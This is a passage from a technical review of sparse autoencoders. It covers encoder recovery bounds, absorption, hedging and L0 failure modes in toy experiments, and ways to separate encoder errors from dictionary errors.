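One result in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (Nguyen, Wong and Hegde, 2018) goes well beyond the coherence guarantee, allowing up to $n/\log n$ active features if the largest cosine is at most $1/\log^2 n$. The strengths can be positive or negative, but they must average zero and be bounded away from zero. The encoder keeps any reading whose absolute value exceeds half the smallest possible absolute strength. With high probability, it recovers the active set and the sign of every strength.

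With that many active features, the worst-case interference would be far larger than a feature's own strength. Interference usually stays small because the strengths have random signs, so the contributions cancel. In Vompa's theorem, the random directions have the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that the number of features is at most a constant multiple of the number of dimensions and that the dictionary is well conditioned.

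Nguyen and colleagues prove much weaker results for non-negative strengths, the case relevant to an ordinary ReLU autoencoder. These results require every cosine to be at most $\delta/k$ and $k$ to be at most of order $1/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ again measures the error in the encoder weights. They call the limit on $k$ "rather restrictive" and suggest that it may come from their method of proof.

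O'Neill and colleagues find no contradiction between their theorem and the positive results of Rangamani and Nguyen. They point out that those results assume weights near the true dictionary and inputs from a suitable distribution, and establish only approximate or probable success, whereas the theorem concerns exact recovery of every code. They add that an encoder with several layers or repeated corrections can avoid the limit on rank.

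This is right, but the two sides agree mainly because finding the active set only requires readings to fall on the correct side of a threshold, while recovering exact strengths requires the interference to vanish. Good initial weights and favourable inputs matter less, since the impossibility theorem applies even if the encoder weights equal the planted directions, and under the assumptions of Rangamani and colleagues a ReLU layer can find the active set on every permitted input.

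### How many dimensions are enough

Garg and colleagues show how the requirement grows when the encoder has to work on every input with at most $k$ active features. They cite a classical result that per-input inference, choosing the code with the smallest sum of absolute strengths that reproduces the input, can recover every code exactly with a number of dimensions of order $k\log(N/k)$. For linear readings with a fixed error tolerance, they prove that order $k^2\log N$ is enough and that at least order

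$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{N}{k}$$

is necessary. The lower bound also holds when features are either on or off and each latent only has to fall on the right side of its own threshold. It therefore limits recovery of the active set as well as the strengths. It covers encoders with a bias and an increasing activation function but not TopK.

The upper bound comes from the coherence argument. Keeping the total interference of $k$ features below a fixed tolerance requires cosines of order $1/k$. Random directions achieve a coherence of $\mu$ in about $\log N/\mu^2$ dimensions.

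The proof of the lower bound refines the rank argument of O'Neill and colleagues. A matrix with ones on its diagonal must have high rank if all its other entries are small, even if they aren't zero. With too few dimensions, every large enough group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than about $1/k$. Garg and colleagues use a theorem about graphs to show that there must be many such pairs, so at least one latent has $2k$ features that interfere strongly with it. At least $k$ of these shift its reading in the same direction, and activating them together causes an error.

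Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap with a million features, 100 of them active. They say nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, and note that a typical language-model layer, with 4,096 dimensions, has enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery. Garg and colleagues don't give the 920 and 20,000 figures, which come from setting the unknown constants in the formulas to 1 and so indicate only scale. In their own experiments on per-input inference, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that recovery began to work at a constant of about 2, which would raise 920 to about 1,840.

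Two of the one-pass results have explicit constants, so we can calculate what they require in the same example. The table assumes every active feature has strength 1.

| Requirement | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input inference, exact on every input | $k\ln(N/k)$, constant set to 1 | 920 |
| One pass, whole active set right with probability 0.99 (Vompa) | $8k\ln(2N/0.01)$ | 15,300 |
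| One pass, active set right on every input, lower bound | $(k^2/\ln k)\ln(N/k)$, constant set to 1 | 20,000 |
| One pass, active set right on every input, random construction | $16k^2\ln N$ | 2.2 million |

The random construction needs more dimensions than there are features, so at this size it is worse than giving each feature its own dimension. Linear recovery is not known to work with 20,000 dimensions.

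A layer with 4,096 dimensions can still give good firing scores. With random directions, the interference in this example has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/4096}=0.156$. If the encoder weights equal the planted directions and every threshold is 0.7, the normal approximation gives about 97 hits, three misses and four false alarms on a typical input. Support precision is then about 0.96 and support recall about 0.97, although the encoder recovers the whole active set on well under 1% of inputs. Unequal strengths would lower these scores, because a weak feature's reading is closer to the interference.

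## Missed and false firings that training itself produces

When the planted directions are orthogonal, they don't interfere, and a one-pass encoder whose weights equal those directions can fire exactly when it should. Trained autoencoders still sometimes misfire on such data because other weights have a lower loss. The causes found in toy experiments are a sparsity penalty that favors latents staying off (absorption), too few latents (hedging) and a wrong L0. None of the three main studies computed firing precision or recall on its planted data. The absorption study reports a few sample activations and the other two report only weights, cosines and losses, so readers mostly have to calculate the effect on firing from the published weights and probabilities.

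### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, planted four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1 when active. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all of them. The team then let feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, still on 5% of inputs. Feature 0 is now a parent and feature 1 its child, in the way that the word "short" always brings with it the feature "starts with S". The latents for features 2 and 3 stayed correct, but the other two changed:

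| | Encoder fires on | Decoder adds |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 0 (parent) | Feature 0 without feature 1 | Feature 0 |
| Latent 1 (child) | Feature 1 | Features 0 and 1 together |

In 100,000 inputs, the parent feature is active alone on 20,000 and together with the child feature on 5,000. Correct latents would fire 30,000 times, once on each parent-only input and twice on each input with both. With absorption they fire 25,000 times, because the child's latent adds both features' directions to the reconstruction and the parent's latent doesn't need to fire. The reconstruction is exact either way, so training favors absorption, which has the lower sparsity penalty.

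The saving lowers latent 0's recall to 0.80, because the latent misses 5,000 of the 25,000 occasions when its feature is active. Its precision is 1 and its F1 is 0.89, although its decoder direction is perfect. Latent 1 fires exactly when the child is active, but if its decoder direction is an equal mixture of the parent and child directions, its cosine with each is only 0.71. Nearest matching could then assign it to either feature. If it is matched to the parent, its recall drops to 0.20 and its F1 to 0.33, without any change in the autoencoder.

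Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss. They take the weights

$$w_0=d_0-\delta d_1,\quad w_1=d_1,\quad v_0=d_0,\quad v_1=d_1+\delta d_0,$$

where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). When both features are active, latent 0 outputs $1-\delta$ and latent 1 outputs 1. The decoder's sum is $d_0+d_1$ for every $\delta$, while the L1 cost is $2-\delta$. Any positive penalty therefore favours full absorption.

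The proof lets $v_1$ grow longer than 1, which exaggerates the reduction in the sparsity penalty. With unit-length decoder directions, latent 1 would have to output $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the penalty would fall from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1. The conclusion still holds because the penalty keeps falling as $\delta$ increases from 0 to 1.

Firing recall doesn't decline smoothly along this path. Latent 0 has a positive output until $\delta$ reaches 1, so its recall stays at 1 and then drops at once to 0.80. In a variant of the toy experiment, the parent's strength varied around 1, and absorption stopped short of that point:

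| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

When the child feature is present, the parent latent's output drops by about 0.78, so the latent does not fire if the parent feature is weaker than that. How often this happens depends on what the stated "variance of 0.1" means. If 0.1 is the standard deviation, the parent is almost never that weak, and recall stays above 0.99. If 0.1 is the variance, the latent misses about a quarter of the inputs with a child, and recall is about 0.95. F1 would barely drop in either case, even though the latent's output falls by more than three quarters whenever the child appears.

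The parent latent's output still dropped when feature 1 did not strictly imply feature 0, but only to 0.67 when 5% of feature 1's occurrences lacked feature 0. In the samples printed for this version, every latent fires when it should.

Autoencoders trained without an L1 penalty can also show absorption. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK autoencoder with $k=2$ on 12 orthogonal features. The parent was active on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15% of all inputs. The weights showed clear absorption. Complete absorption would give the parent latent a recall of 0.40.

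This experiment is also an example of an L0 that is too low. An average of 2.14 features are active per input, so correct latents would need to fire slightly more often than $k$ allows. With full absorption, the average number of firings is 1.90, which is within the limit. If $k$ had been 2.2, the correct dictionary would have reconstructed the data exactly, and absorption would have had no advantage.

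*HiPACE* (2026) puts a number on when absorption pays, though for a different failure. Suppose $k$ children of one family are active together, and each has a part of its own, of size $\alpha$, beside the direction they share. One latent for the whole family leaves a squared error of $k\alpha^2$, and separate latents for the children leave none but fire $k$ times. If each firing costs $\lambda$, the single latent is cheaper when

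$$k\alpha^2+\lambda<k\lambda\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1},$$

which is the threshold that *HiPACE* gives. For three active children with $\alpha=0.5$ it is 0.375. With one active child it is infinite, yet in the four-feature toy experiment a single child was enough and any positive penalty would do. The two accounts don't conflict, because they use the word "absorption" for different things. In *HiPACE* the general direction survives and the specific features lose their latents, so recall suffers for the children. In the four-feature experiment it suffers for the parent.

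Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested. They could score firing directly because the first letter of a word is known even in a real model. In an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2b, one latent detected words beginning with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but it activated about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction.

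### Hedging

Matryoshka training was designed partly to prevent absorption. Bussmann and colleagues tested it on a similar planted hierarchy. The standard autoencoder's parent latent didn't fire when a child was active, while the Matryoshka version recovered the true features. If the first group contains only the parent latent, that group's squared error on an input $d_0+d_1$ is 1 when the latent fires correctly and 2 when it doesn't fire, so the missed firing increases the training loss.

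But a first group with one latent is a very narrow autoencoder, and narrowness causes a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) isolated this problem by training an autoencoder with one latent on two orthogonal features, both with strength 1. Feature 1 was active on 25% of inputs. Ideally, the latent would represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2.

When the features were independent, the latent tracked feature 1 alone. The decoder bias picked up feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, equal to that feature's probability of being active. When feature 2 was instead a child of feature 1, active a fifth of the time its parent was, the latent's encoder and decoder both tilted towards it. The latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the parent. This effect, called *hedging*, differs from absorption, which changes the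 parent latent's encoder but not its decoder direction.

Reconstruction error alone accounts for a tilt of this size. Ignoring the biases, the best direction for a single latent is the leading eigenvector of

$$\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.05\\0.05&0.05\end{pmatrix},$$

which is proportional to $(1,\,0.24)$. A latent along feature 1 has an average squared error of 0.050, and the tilted one has 0.038. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't remove the tilt, since the latent already fires on every input with a child.

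For the same reason, the tilt does no harm to firing here. The child never occurs without the parent, so a positive weight on the child can't produce a false alarm. Other dependencies between the features have different effects. The table assumes equal strengths and a latent that fires whenever its weights give a positive reading:

| Relation to feature 1 | Component of feature 2 in the latent | Precision | Recall |
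|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | 1 | 1 |
| Child of feature 1 | Positive | 1 | 1 |
| Positively correlated | Positive | 0.77 | 1 |
| Negatively correlated | Negative | 1 | 1 |

Only the positive correlation produces false firings. Feature 2 was active on 20% of the inputs with feature 1 and on 10% of the others, so it occurred without feature 1 on 7.5% of all inputs, and the tilted latent also fires on those. Chanin and colleagues found this tilt with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not with 0.1, because the extra firings add to the penalty. A negative component remains under a stronger penalty. It lowers the latent's output whenever both features are active, and if feature strengths varied, it could make the latent miss feature 1 when it is weak and feature 2 is strong.

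A second latent fixed both correlated cases, even with the weak penalty. Widening the autoencoder helps less in the hierarchical case, because having two latents makes absorption possible. To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b and measured how far the existing decoder directions moved along the new ones, beyond what chance would produce. The movement was much smaller in wide autoencoders but still above chance at 65,536 latents.

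Hedging adds a positive component of the child to the parent's encoder weights, and absorption adds a negative one. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to make the two effects cancel by multiplying the Matryoshka loss for the first group by a factor $\beta$. Their test had a parent active on 25% of inputs and three children, each active on 15% of the inputs where the parent was active. Only the parent latent was in the first group. Setting $\beta$ to zero, which gives an ordinary autoencoder, produced absorption. Training the parent latent on the first group's loss alone, which is equivalent to an infinite $\beta$, produced hedging. At $\beta=0.25$ the weights were nearly correct.

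They scored this by cosine similarity, and firing scores would probably rank the versions differently. If all three children were fully absorbed, the parent latent would fire only when none of them was active, and its recall would be $0.85^3=0.61$. The hedged and balanced parent latents would both have perfect precision and recall, because the children never occur without the parent. On a strict hierarchy, hedging damages a latent's direction and strength but doesn't change when it fires. This may be part of why Matryoshka autoencoders have the best F1 on SynthSAEBench.

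When the children were active 2%, 20% and 50% of the time the parent was, no single $\beta$ made absorption and hedging cancel for every child. The best value, $\beta=0.17$, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one. On Gemma-2-2b, giving each group about three quarters of the next larger group's weight did better on sparse probing than standard Matryoshka training or training without Matryoshka groups.

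### The wrong L0

An autoencoder with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each was active on 40% of inputs, so an average of 2 features were active per input (the true L0). Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They started a second autoencoder at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a positive component of feature 0. The component was negative when the correlation was −0.4 and absent when the features were uncorrelated.

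A larger version had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average and random correlations. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and those for frequent features were especially bad. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct. The mixtures at low L0 reduce reconstruction error, so they are not a failure of optimisation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an autoencoder with the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, against 2.73 for the trained one. The wrong dictionary would therefore look better on a plot of reconstruction against sparsity, which is the usual way to compare architectures.

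They also prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum when L0 is too low. Let $A$ be the event that latent $i$ fires, feature $j$ is active and latent $j$ doesn't make the top $K$. If latent $i$'s direction tilts towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the expected error changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-2\,\Pr(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j\mid A],$$

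where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the features' strengths. On $A$, a tilted latent $i$ supplies some of the direction that latent $j$ leaves out.

The theorem doesn't quite match the experiments. Both strengths are positive, so the rate is always negative and a *positive* tilt always helps, even for features that are independent or negatively correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that the sign of the tilt follows the correlation, and their experiments show this, but it doesn't follow from the formula. This is probably because the theorem assumes an autoencoder without biases. A decoder bias can supply the average of what the inactive latents leave out, as it did for the independent feature in the hedging experiment. A tilt then helps only if feature $j$ is more or less common than usual when latent $i$ fires.

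The decoder cosines don't show how the latents fire, but a fixed number of firings limits the scores here too, even for the true dictionary. With hits pooled over all latents, recall is at most 0.45 at an L0 of 5, and precision is at most 0.61 if 18 latents fire per input. But an autoencoder doesn't have to use all 18. With orthogonal directions, the true dictionary reads zero for inactive features, so only about 11 of its latents would fire. A high L0 allows the correct solution but doesn't favour it, while a low L0 pushes training away from that solution.

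When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the autoencoder learned the correct features, but many latents stayed wrong when they began at 2 and raised it to 11. JumpReLU autoencoders settled near the true L0 over a wide range of penalties. The right L0 also depends on width. With 25 latents for the 50 features, the best value was near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features active at once, though hedging still caused some mixing.

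Without planted features, the true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing it using the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, which is higher when latents share a mixed-in feature. On the planted data, this average was lowest at the true L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, it indicated an L0 of about 200 to 250, close to where sparse-probing scores with 16 latents per concept were best. They conclude that the L0 of most public autoencoders is too low.

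The best L0 appears to be lower when latents are scored directly on whether they fire for first letters. In the absorption study, Chanin and colleagues found high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0, the same trade-off as on SynthSAEBench. The mean F1 of single latents was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 of the same model, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. The two studies used different autoencoders and concepts, and a probe with 16 latents can make up for one latent's missed firings. Still, the best L0 for the whole dictionary may not give a particular latent its best F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

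### Later challenges

In all these experiments, most latents line up with planted features and the faults follow a recognisable pattern. This may not be typical, since *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a different result with about eight features active at once. It lists several possible reasons for the difference, including denser data, a plain L1 autoencoder with no method for reviving dead latents, and a strict definition of success, which requires a latent to have a cosine of at least 0.95 with a feature of its own. The cosine measures only direction, so the hedged latent with weights proportional to $(1,\,0.24)$ would pass with 0.97, while the absorbing child latent would fail with 0.71 even though it fires perfectly.

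*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) describes another cause of missed firings, this time in vision models. These models divide an image into patches, and a latent for grass may fire on some patches of a lawn but not others. The usual loss treats each patch separately, so it does not favour a latent that covers the whole lawn. Mencattini and colleagues split each patch's code into a smooth part, which should be similar in neighbouring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. On synthetic data with known dictionaries, this improved concept recovery in 288 of 300 settings. However, they generated that data from the same two kinds of component, which gives their method an advantage it may not have on real images.

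## Telling encoder errors from decoder errors

A latent can fire at the wrong times because of an error in its decoder direction, in the encoder, or in both. With a handful of orthogonal features, the experimenter can find the cause by inspecting the weights. This is rarely practical with a hundred or more overlapping features, so the experimenter has to score the encoder and decoder separately and then replace one of them.

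### Scoring each half

Decoder cosine comes first because it can be computed from the weights alone. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compute it after one-to-one matching and also compare the lengths of the matched vectors. In their experiments the lengths were almost always right, and substituting the true lengths did not change recovery, so the dictionary errors they found were errors of direction.

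Support precision and support recall, computed with the same pairing, then measure whether the right latents fire. If the cosine is high but the support scores are low, the error is probably in the encoder. When the cosine is low, the pairing may be close to arbitrary, which makes the support scores hard to interpret.

Code MCC comes last because it doesn't separate encoder errors from decoder errors. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can have the right directions but fire the wrong latents, and still get the same code MCC as one with the wrong directions that passes the information through latents that happen to correlate with the features. Code MCC is still worth computing, since good support scores with a low code MCC suggest that the right latents fire at the wrong strengths.

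Code MCC usually pairs latents with features by activity, so a latent whose decoder direction aligns with one feature but which fires for another can raise code MCC while lowering the support scores. Recomputing code MCC with the pairs from the decoder cosines would reveal the mismatch.

### Replacing the encoder

These scores locate the fault only roughly. A more direct test keeps the learned dictionary fixed, discards the encoder, and solves for the code of each input separately:

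$$\min_h\ \tfrac12\|x-b-Vh\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1 ,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the decoder directions. FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, is a standard way to solve this. Leaving out the momentum term that speeds it up, each step is

$$h\leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\big(h+\eta V^\top(x-b-Vh)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the function $S_{\eta\lambda}$ moves every entry towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, setting to zero any entry that would cross it. Starting from $h=0$, the first step takes the dot product of the input with each decoder direction and applies a threshold, as a one-pass encoder with those weights would. Later steps work on the remainder $x-b-Vh$, which removes much of the interference by subtracting the contributions of latents already in use. A latent that entered by mistake can also drop out, whereas Matching Pursuit keeps every latent it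 has picked. FISTA typically needs 100 to 300 steps per input.

In the example with five features in four dimensions, no fixed threshold could detect feature 5 correctly on the seven inputs discussed earlier. But with a small $\lambda$, the solution of the minimisation problem has exactly the right non-zero entries on all seven. On $(2,2,0,0)$, for example, using latent 5 would require negative entries elsewhere to cancel it, which would give a larger L1 penalty than using latents 1 and 2 alone.

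With planted data, the experimenter can also run the same algorithm on the true dictionary, which researchers call an oracle. There are then four combinations to compare:

| | Learned dictionary | True dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | The trained autoencoder | An encoder trained with the decoder fixed at the planted directions |
| Per-input inference | FISTA on the frozen decoder | The oracle |

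If FISTA on the frozen decoder does much better than the autoencoder, the dictionary allows more accurate firing than the encoder achieves. If only the oracle does well, the dictionary is the problem. If even the oracle does badly, there may be too many active features for the number of dimensions, or $\lambda$ may be badly chosen.

When the dictionary's directions are badly wrong, no inference method can produce the right code, so replacing the encoder will gain little however poor the encoder is. A small gain therefore shows that the dictionary is bad but leaves the encoder's quality unknown. Judging the encoder requires the top right cell of the table, or at least an autoencoder whose dictionary is nearly right.

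An oracle's high code MCC is weaker evidence about firing than a high support score would be. The L1 penalty shrinks strengths, so with unit-length directions, a feature that occurs alone disappears from the code if its strength is below $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as in the main experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, this would lower even the oracle's support recall by about a tenth but hardly change its code MCC.

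### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues filled in the top right cell. Their data had 16 planted features in eight dimensions, with three active on each input. They compared a standard one-pass encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has a hidden layer between input and code. They also tested two methods that infer the code for each input by optimisation: the autoencoder's dictionary without its encoder, and sparse coding, which learns its own dictionary.

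They ran the comparison in three conditions. With known codes, they trained the encoders directly on the true strengths, so no dictionary was involved. With a known dictionary, they fixed the decoder at the planted directions and trained only the encoder to reconstruct the input. In the last condition, the methods had to learn both, as in ordinary use. The scores are approximate:

| | One-pass autoencoder | MLP encoder | Autoencoder's dictionary, per-input inference | Sparse coding |
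|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known codes, code MCC | 0.5 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Known dictionary, code MCC | Lowest | Nearly 10% above the autoencoder | Highest, about 0.75 | – |
| Neither known, code MCC | About 0.7 | Slightly above the autoencoder | Similar to the autoencoder | Over 10% above the others |
| Neither known, dictionary MCC | Lowest | About 10% above the autoencoder | Same dictionary as the autoencoder | About 10% above the autoencoder |

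(In the known-dictionary condition, per-input inference used the planted directions.)

The known-dictionary row gives the clearest evidence of encoder error. The MLP and the one-pass encoder had the same perfect decoder and the same reconstruction loss, so the difference between them must come from the encoder. Optimising each code separately did better still. The theorem that no one-pass encoder can recover every code exactly does not give the size of the shortfall, which here was noticeable but not dramatic.

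The size of the gap is hard to generalise from, partly because half of the planted strengths were negative, which limits the code MCC of any ReLU encoder. If the dictionary contains $d_i$ but not $-d_i$, the encoder can reconstruct feature $i$ at a negative strength only by firing latents for other features. The gap between the MLP and the one-pass encoder is less affected, because both apply the same kind of nonlinearity at the output.

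In the last condition, replacing the encoder on the learned dictionary made little difference, although the same replacement had given the best score on the true dictionary. Sparse coding improved both the codes and the dictionary. These results would be expected if the learned directions were too inaccurate for better inference to help, and they do not fit well with O'Neill and colleagues' emphasis on the encoder.

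When the codes were known, the MLP's lead over the one-pass encoder was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active at once than in the main set-up. When some features were made more frequent and stronger than others, the ranking of the methods stayed roughly the same, but scores with neither codes nor dictionary known fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. Least-angle regression, a well-established sparse coding algorithm, did considerably better than the paper's gradient-based version, so the main results probably understate what per-input inference can do.

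None of these scores measures firing, and the method with the best code MCC would have very low firing precision. The sparse-coding solutions contained many tiny non-zero values, and before O'Neill and colleagues applied a cut-off, every latent was active on every input. With three of 16 features active, counting any value above zero as firing gives a support recall of 1 and a precision of 0.19. FISTA avoids this problem in principle because its threshold produces exact zeros.

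### A hundred features and a nearly correct dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured the directions, the support and the code MCC. At their smaller scale, they planted 100 features in 47 dimensions, with ten active at once. They compared three ways of inferring codes with each autoencoder's dictionary: its own encoder, FISTA started from zero, and FISTA started from the encoder's output. The two FISTA runs converge to the same answer if they run for long enough, and at 100 steps they did. The team also ran the oracle and a classical method they call DL-FISTA, which alternates between inferring codes with FISTA and updating its dictionary.

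They summarise the outcome in the heading "The bottleneck is the dictionary, not the encoder". For most of their autoencoders, replacing the encoder left the code MCC between about 0.15 and 0.4, while DL-FISTA, using its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95. The oracle stayed at 0.95 or above on familiar combinations of features at every scale they tested.

The TopK autoencoder with 100 features doesn't fit that conclusion. Its mean decoder cosine was 0.93, and about 90% of its directions were close to planted ones, yet its support precision was only 0.49. With ten latents firing and ten features active, support recall should be about equal to precision, so the autoencoder also missed roughly half of the active features.

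A rough calculation suggests that even a perfect dictionary wouldn't have raised this one-pass encoder's support precision far above the measured 0.49. In 47 dimensions, ten active features with strengths between 0 and 1 produce interference with a standard deviation of about 0.27, more than half the average strength. If the directions are random and of equal length, and the encoder weights equal them, TopK would have a support precision of about 0.56. Weights chosen to cancel as much of the overlap between directions as possible would raise this to perhaps 0.65.

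Replacing the encoder also indicates that it caused most of the shortfall in this case. FISTA on the frozen TopK dictionary had a code MCC of about 0.87 on inputs with feature combinations absent from training. Updating the dictionary for five more rounds raised it only to 0.94. In a separate experiment at the same scale, the TopK autoencoder's own encoder stayed around 0.35 to 0.45 on combinations seen in training, even with 100,000 training inputs. These figures come from different runs and slightly different tests, but the encoder probably had the easier test, since new combinations should be harder.

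The caption beside the 0.87 result gives the number of features as 5,000, but the text gives 100. The text is almost certainly right, because the appendix contains the matching plots for 50, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 features, so this plot must be the one for 100.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues mention TopK as an exception and attribute its better dictionary to the hard limit on how many latents fire. This exception is more informative than the other cases because only TopK's dictionary was good enough to make replacing the encoder a fair test of the encoder, and the encoder failed that test.

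The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders are a poor basis for a general conclusion about dictionaries. With 100 features, they fired about 90% of their latents, so training had put little pressure on them to find the planted directions. The penalty coefficient during training was 0.0001, a thousand times smaller than the $\lambda$ used for FISTA, though the two belong to different training procedures and needn't be equal. A stronger penalty might have given better dictionaries.

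### Five thousand features

At 5,000 features, still with ten active at once, the dictionaries themselves were bad. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report decoder cosines of roughly 0.2 to 0.35, and about 0.25 for DL-FISTA. The number of correct firings and the recall in the table follow from their figures for precision and the number of latents firing:

| | Latents firing per input | Support precision | Correct firings per input | Support recall |
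|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 10 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| ReLU | 120 | 0.009 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| JumpReLU | 300 | 0.005 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

Latents picked at random would have a precision of 0.002, so all three did better than chance, but not by enough to be useful. Keeping the same firing latents and refitting their strengths by least squares made code MCC worse, which confirms that the wrong latents were firing.

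Whether the learned directions were better than random depends on the number of dimensions, which the team describes inconsistently. In the main text, the ratio of dimensions to features stays fixed as the number of features grows, so at the ratio used for 100 features, 5,000 features would have 2,350 dimensions. Elsewhere, the team sets the number of dimensions with a formula from compressed sensing, which gives 47 for 100 features but only 125 for 5,000. 125 seems more likely, because the team describes superposition as growing more intense with scale. In 125 dimensions, two unrelated sets of 5,000 random directions would have a mean cosine of about 0.3 after matching. The autoencoders would then have learned almost nothing about the planted directions.

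In that situation the dictionary limits recovery. The oracle shows that the inputs contain enough information, and no encoder could be expected to fire latents correctly for features missing from the dictionary. The support precision of 0.03 is also nearly useless as a measure of the encoder, because it compares each latent with a feature that the latent was never really trained to represent.

A shortage of examples is another, simpler explanation for the failure at this scale. The scaling experiments used 5,000 training inputs. With 5,000 features and ten active on each input, a feature appears only ten times on average. With 100 features and the same number of inputs, each appears about 500 times.

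The team tested the effect of more data only with 100 features. DL-FISTA's code MCC was about 0.5 with 100 training inputs, where each feature again appears ten times on average, and about 0.98 with 1,000. Too little data could therefore also be the main reason both methods failed at 5,000 features. This explanation may not hold for the autoencoders, because at 100 features TopK and ReLU improved only slightly with more data and JumpReLU got worse. An experiment with 5,000 features and a few hundred thousand inputs would help to separate the effects of scale and data.

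### Conflicting statements about the bottleneck

Some passages in the appendix of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* contradict the main conclusion. In one experiment, Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the number of dimensions for 50 to 200 features. The autoencoders stayed at a code MCC of 0.2 to 0.5 even when there were enough dimensions for the oracle to be nearly perfect, and the appendix concludes that "the amortised encoder remains the bottleneck". The experiment can't support this conclusion by itself, because it compares the autoencoders with the oracle and DL-FISTA, which differ from them in both dictionary and inference.

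The appendix describes the gains from replacing the encoder with FISTA on a frozen dictionary as negligible in its discussion of dictionary quality, but elsewhere reports that FISTA consistently improves on the autoencoder, especially for new combinations of features. The choice of $\lambda$, which was 0.1 in the standard experiments, may partly explain the difference. In a search over $\lambda$, FISTA on the frozen dictionaries did better at about 0.5. For ReLU and JumpReLU with 5,000 features, it scored as much as 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the encoder, though this is still far below the oracle's best score of about 0.95.

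The captions and the text conflict more seriously on TopK at large scales. According to the captions, its cosine stays above 0.9 at every size, and its support precision and recall are about 0.5 across sizes. According to the text, its advantage disappears at scale, and its precision is 0.03 with 5,000 features. If the captions were right about the directions and the text about the precision, the encoder would cause almost all of the errors at 5,000 features too. The text is more credible because it gives specific numbers for that size and reports that starting DL-FISTA from the autoencoder's dictionary no longer helps there, which would be very strange if the directions were nearly perfect.

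The results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's heading. The dictionary limited recovery wherever it was badly wrong, as it was for every method at 5,000 features. Where an autoencoder learned the dictionary, the encoder became the main limit.

### New combinations of features

The diagnosis can also depend on which inputs the experimenter uses. In the training data of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the first feature occurs only with features from the first half of the list. In the test data with new combinations, it occurs only with features from the second half. An encoder can learn to use the first-half features as evidence for the first feature, which works on the training data but stops working on the new combinations.

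One experiment used three features in two dimensions, with at most two active at once. The training data contained features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never features 1 and 3. With an extra layer of 256 units, the encoder produced almost perfect codes for the pairs in the training data. When features 1 and 3 were active together, it encoded every input as one of the training pairs, so it got the active features wrong every time.

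On familiar data, this encoder would pass every test described so far, including the comparison with per-input inference. FISTA doesn't use information about which features occurred together, so given a good dictionary it handles the new pair like any other. A one-pass encoder may have the same weakness, since correlated features affect its weights too. The replacement test is therefore worth repeating on combinations absent from training, provided the dictionary was learned well enough for a fair comparison.

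### Replacing encoders in language models

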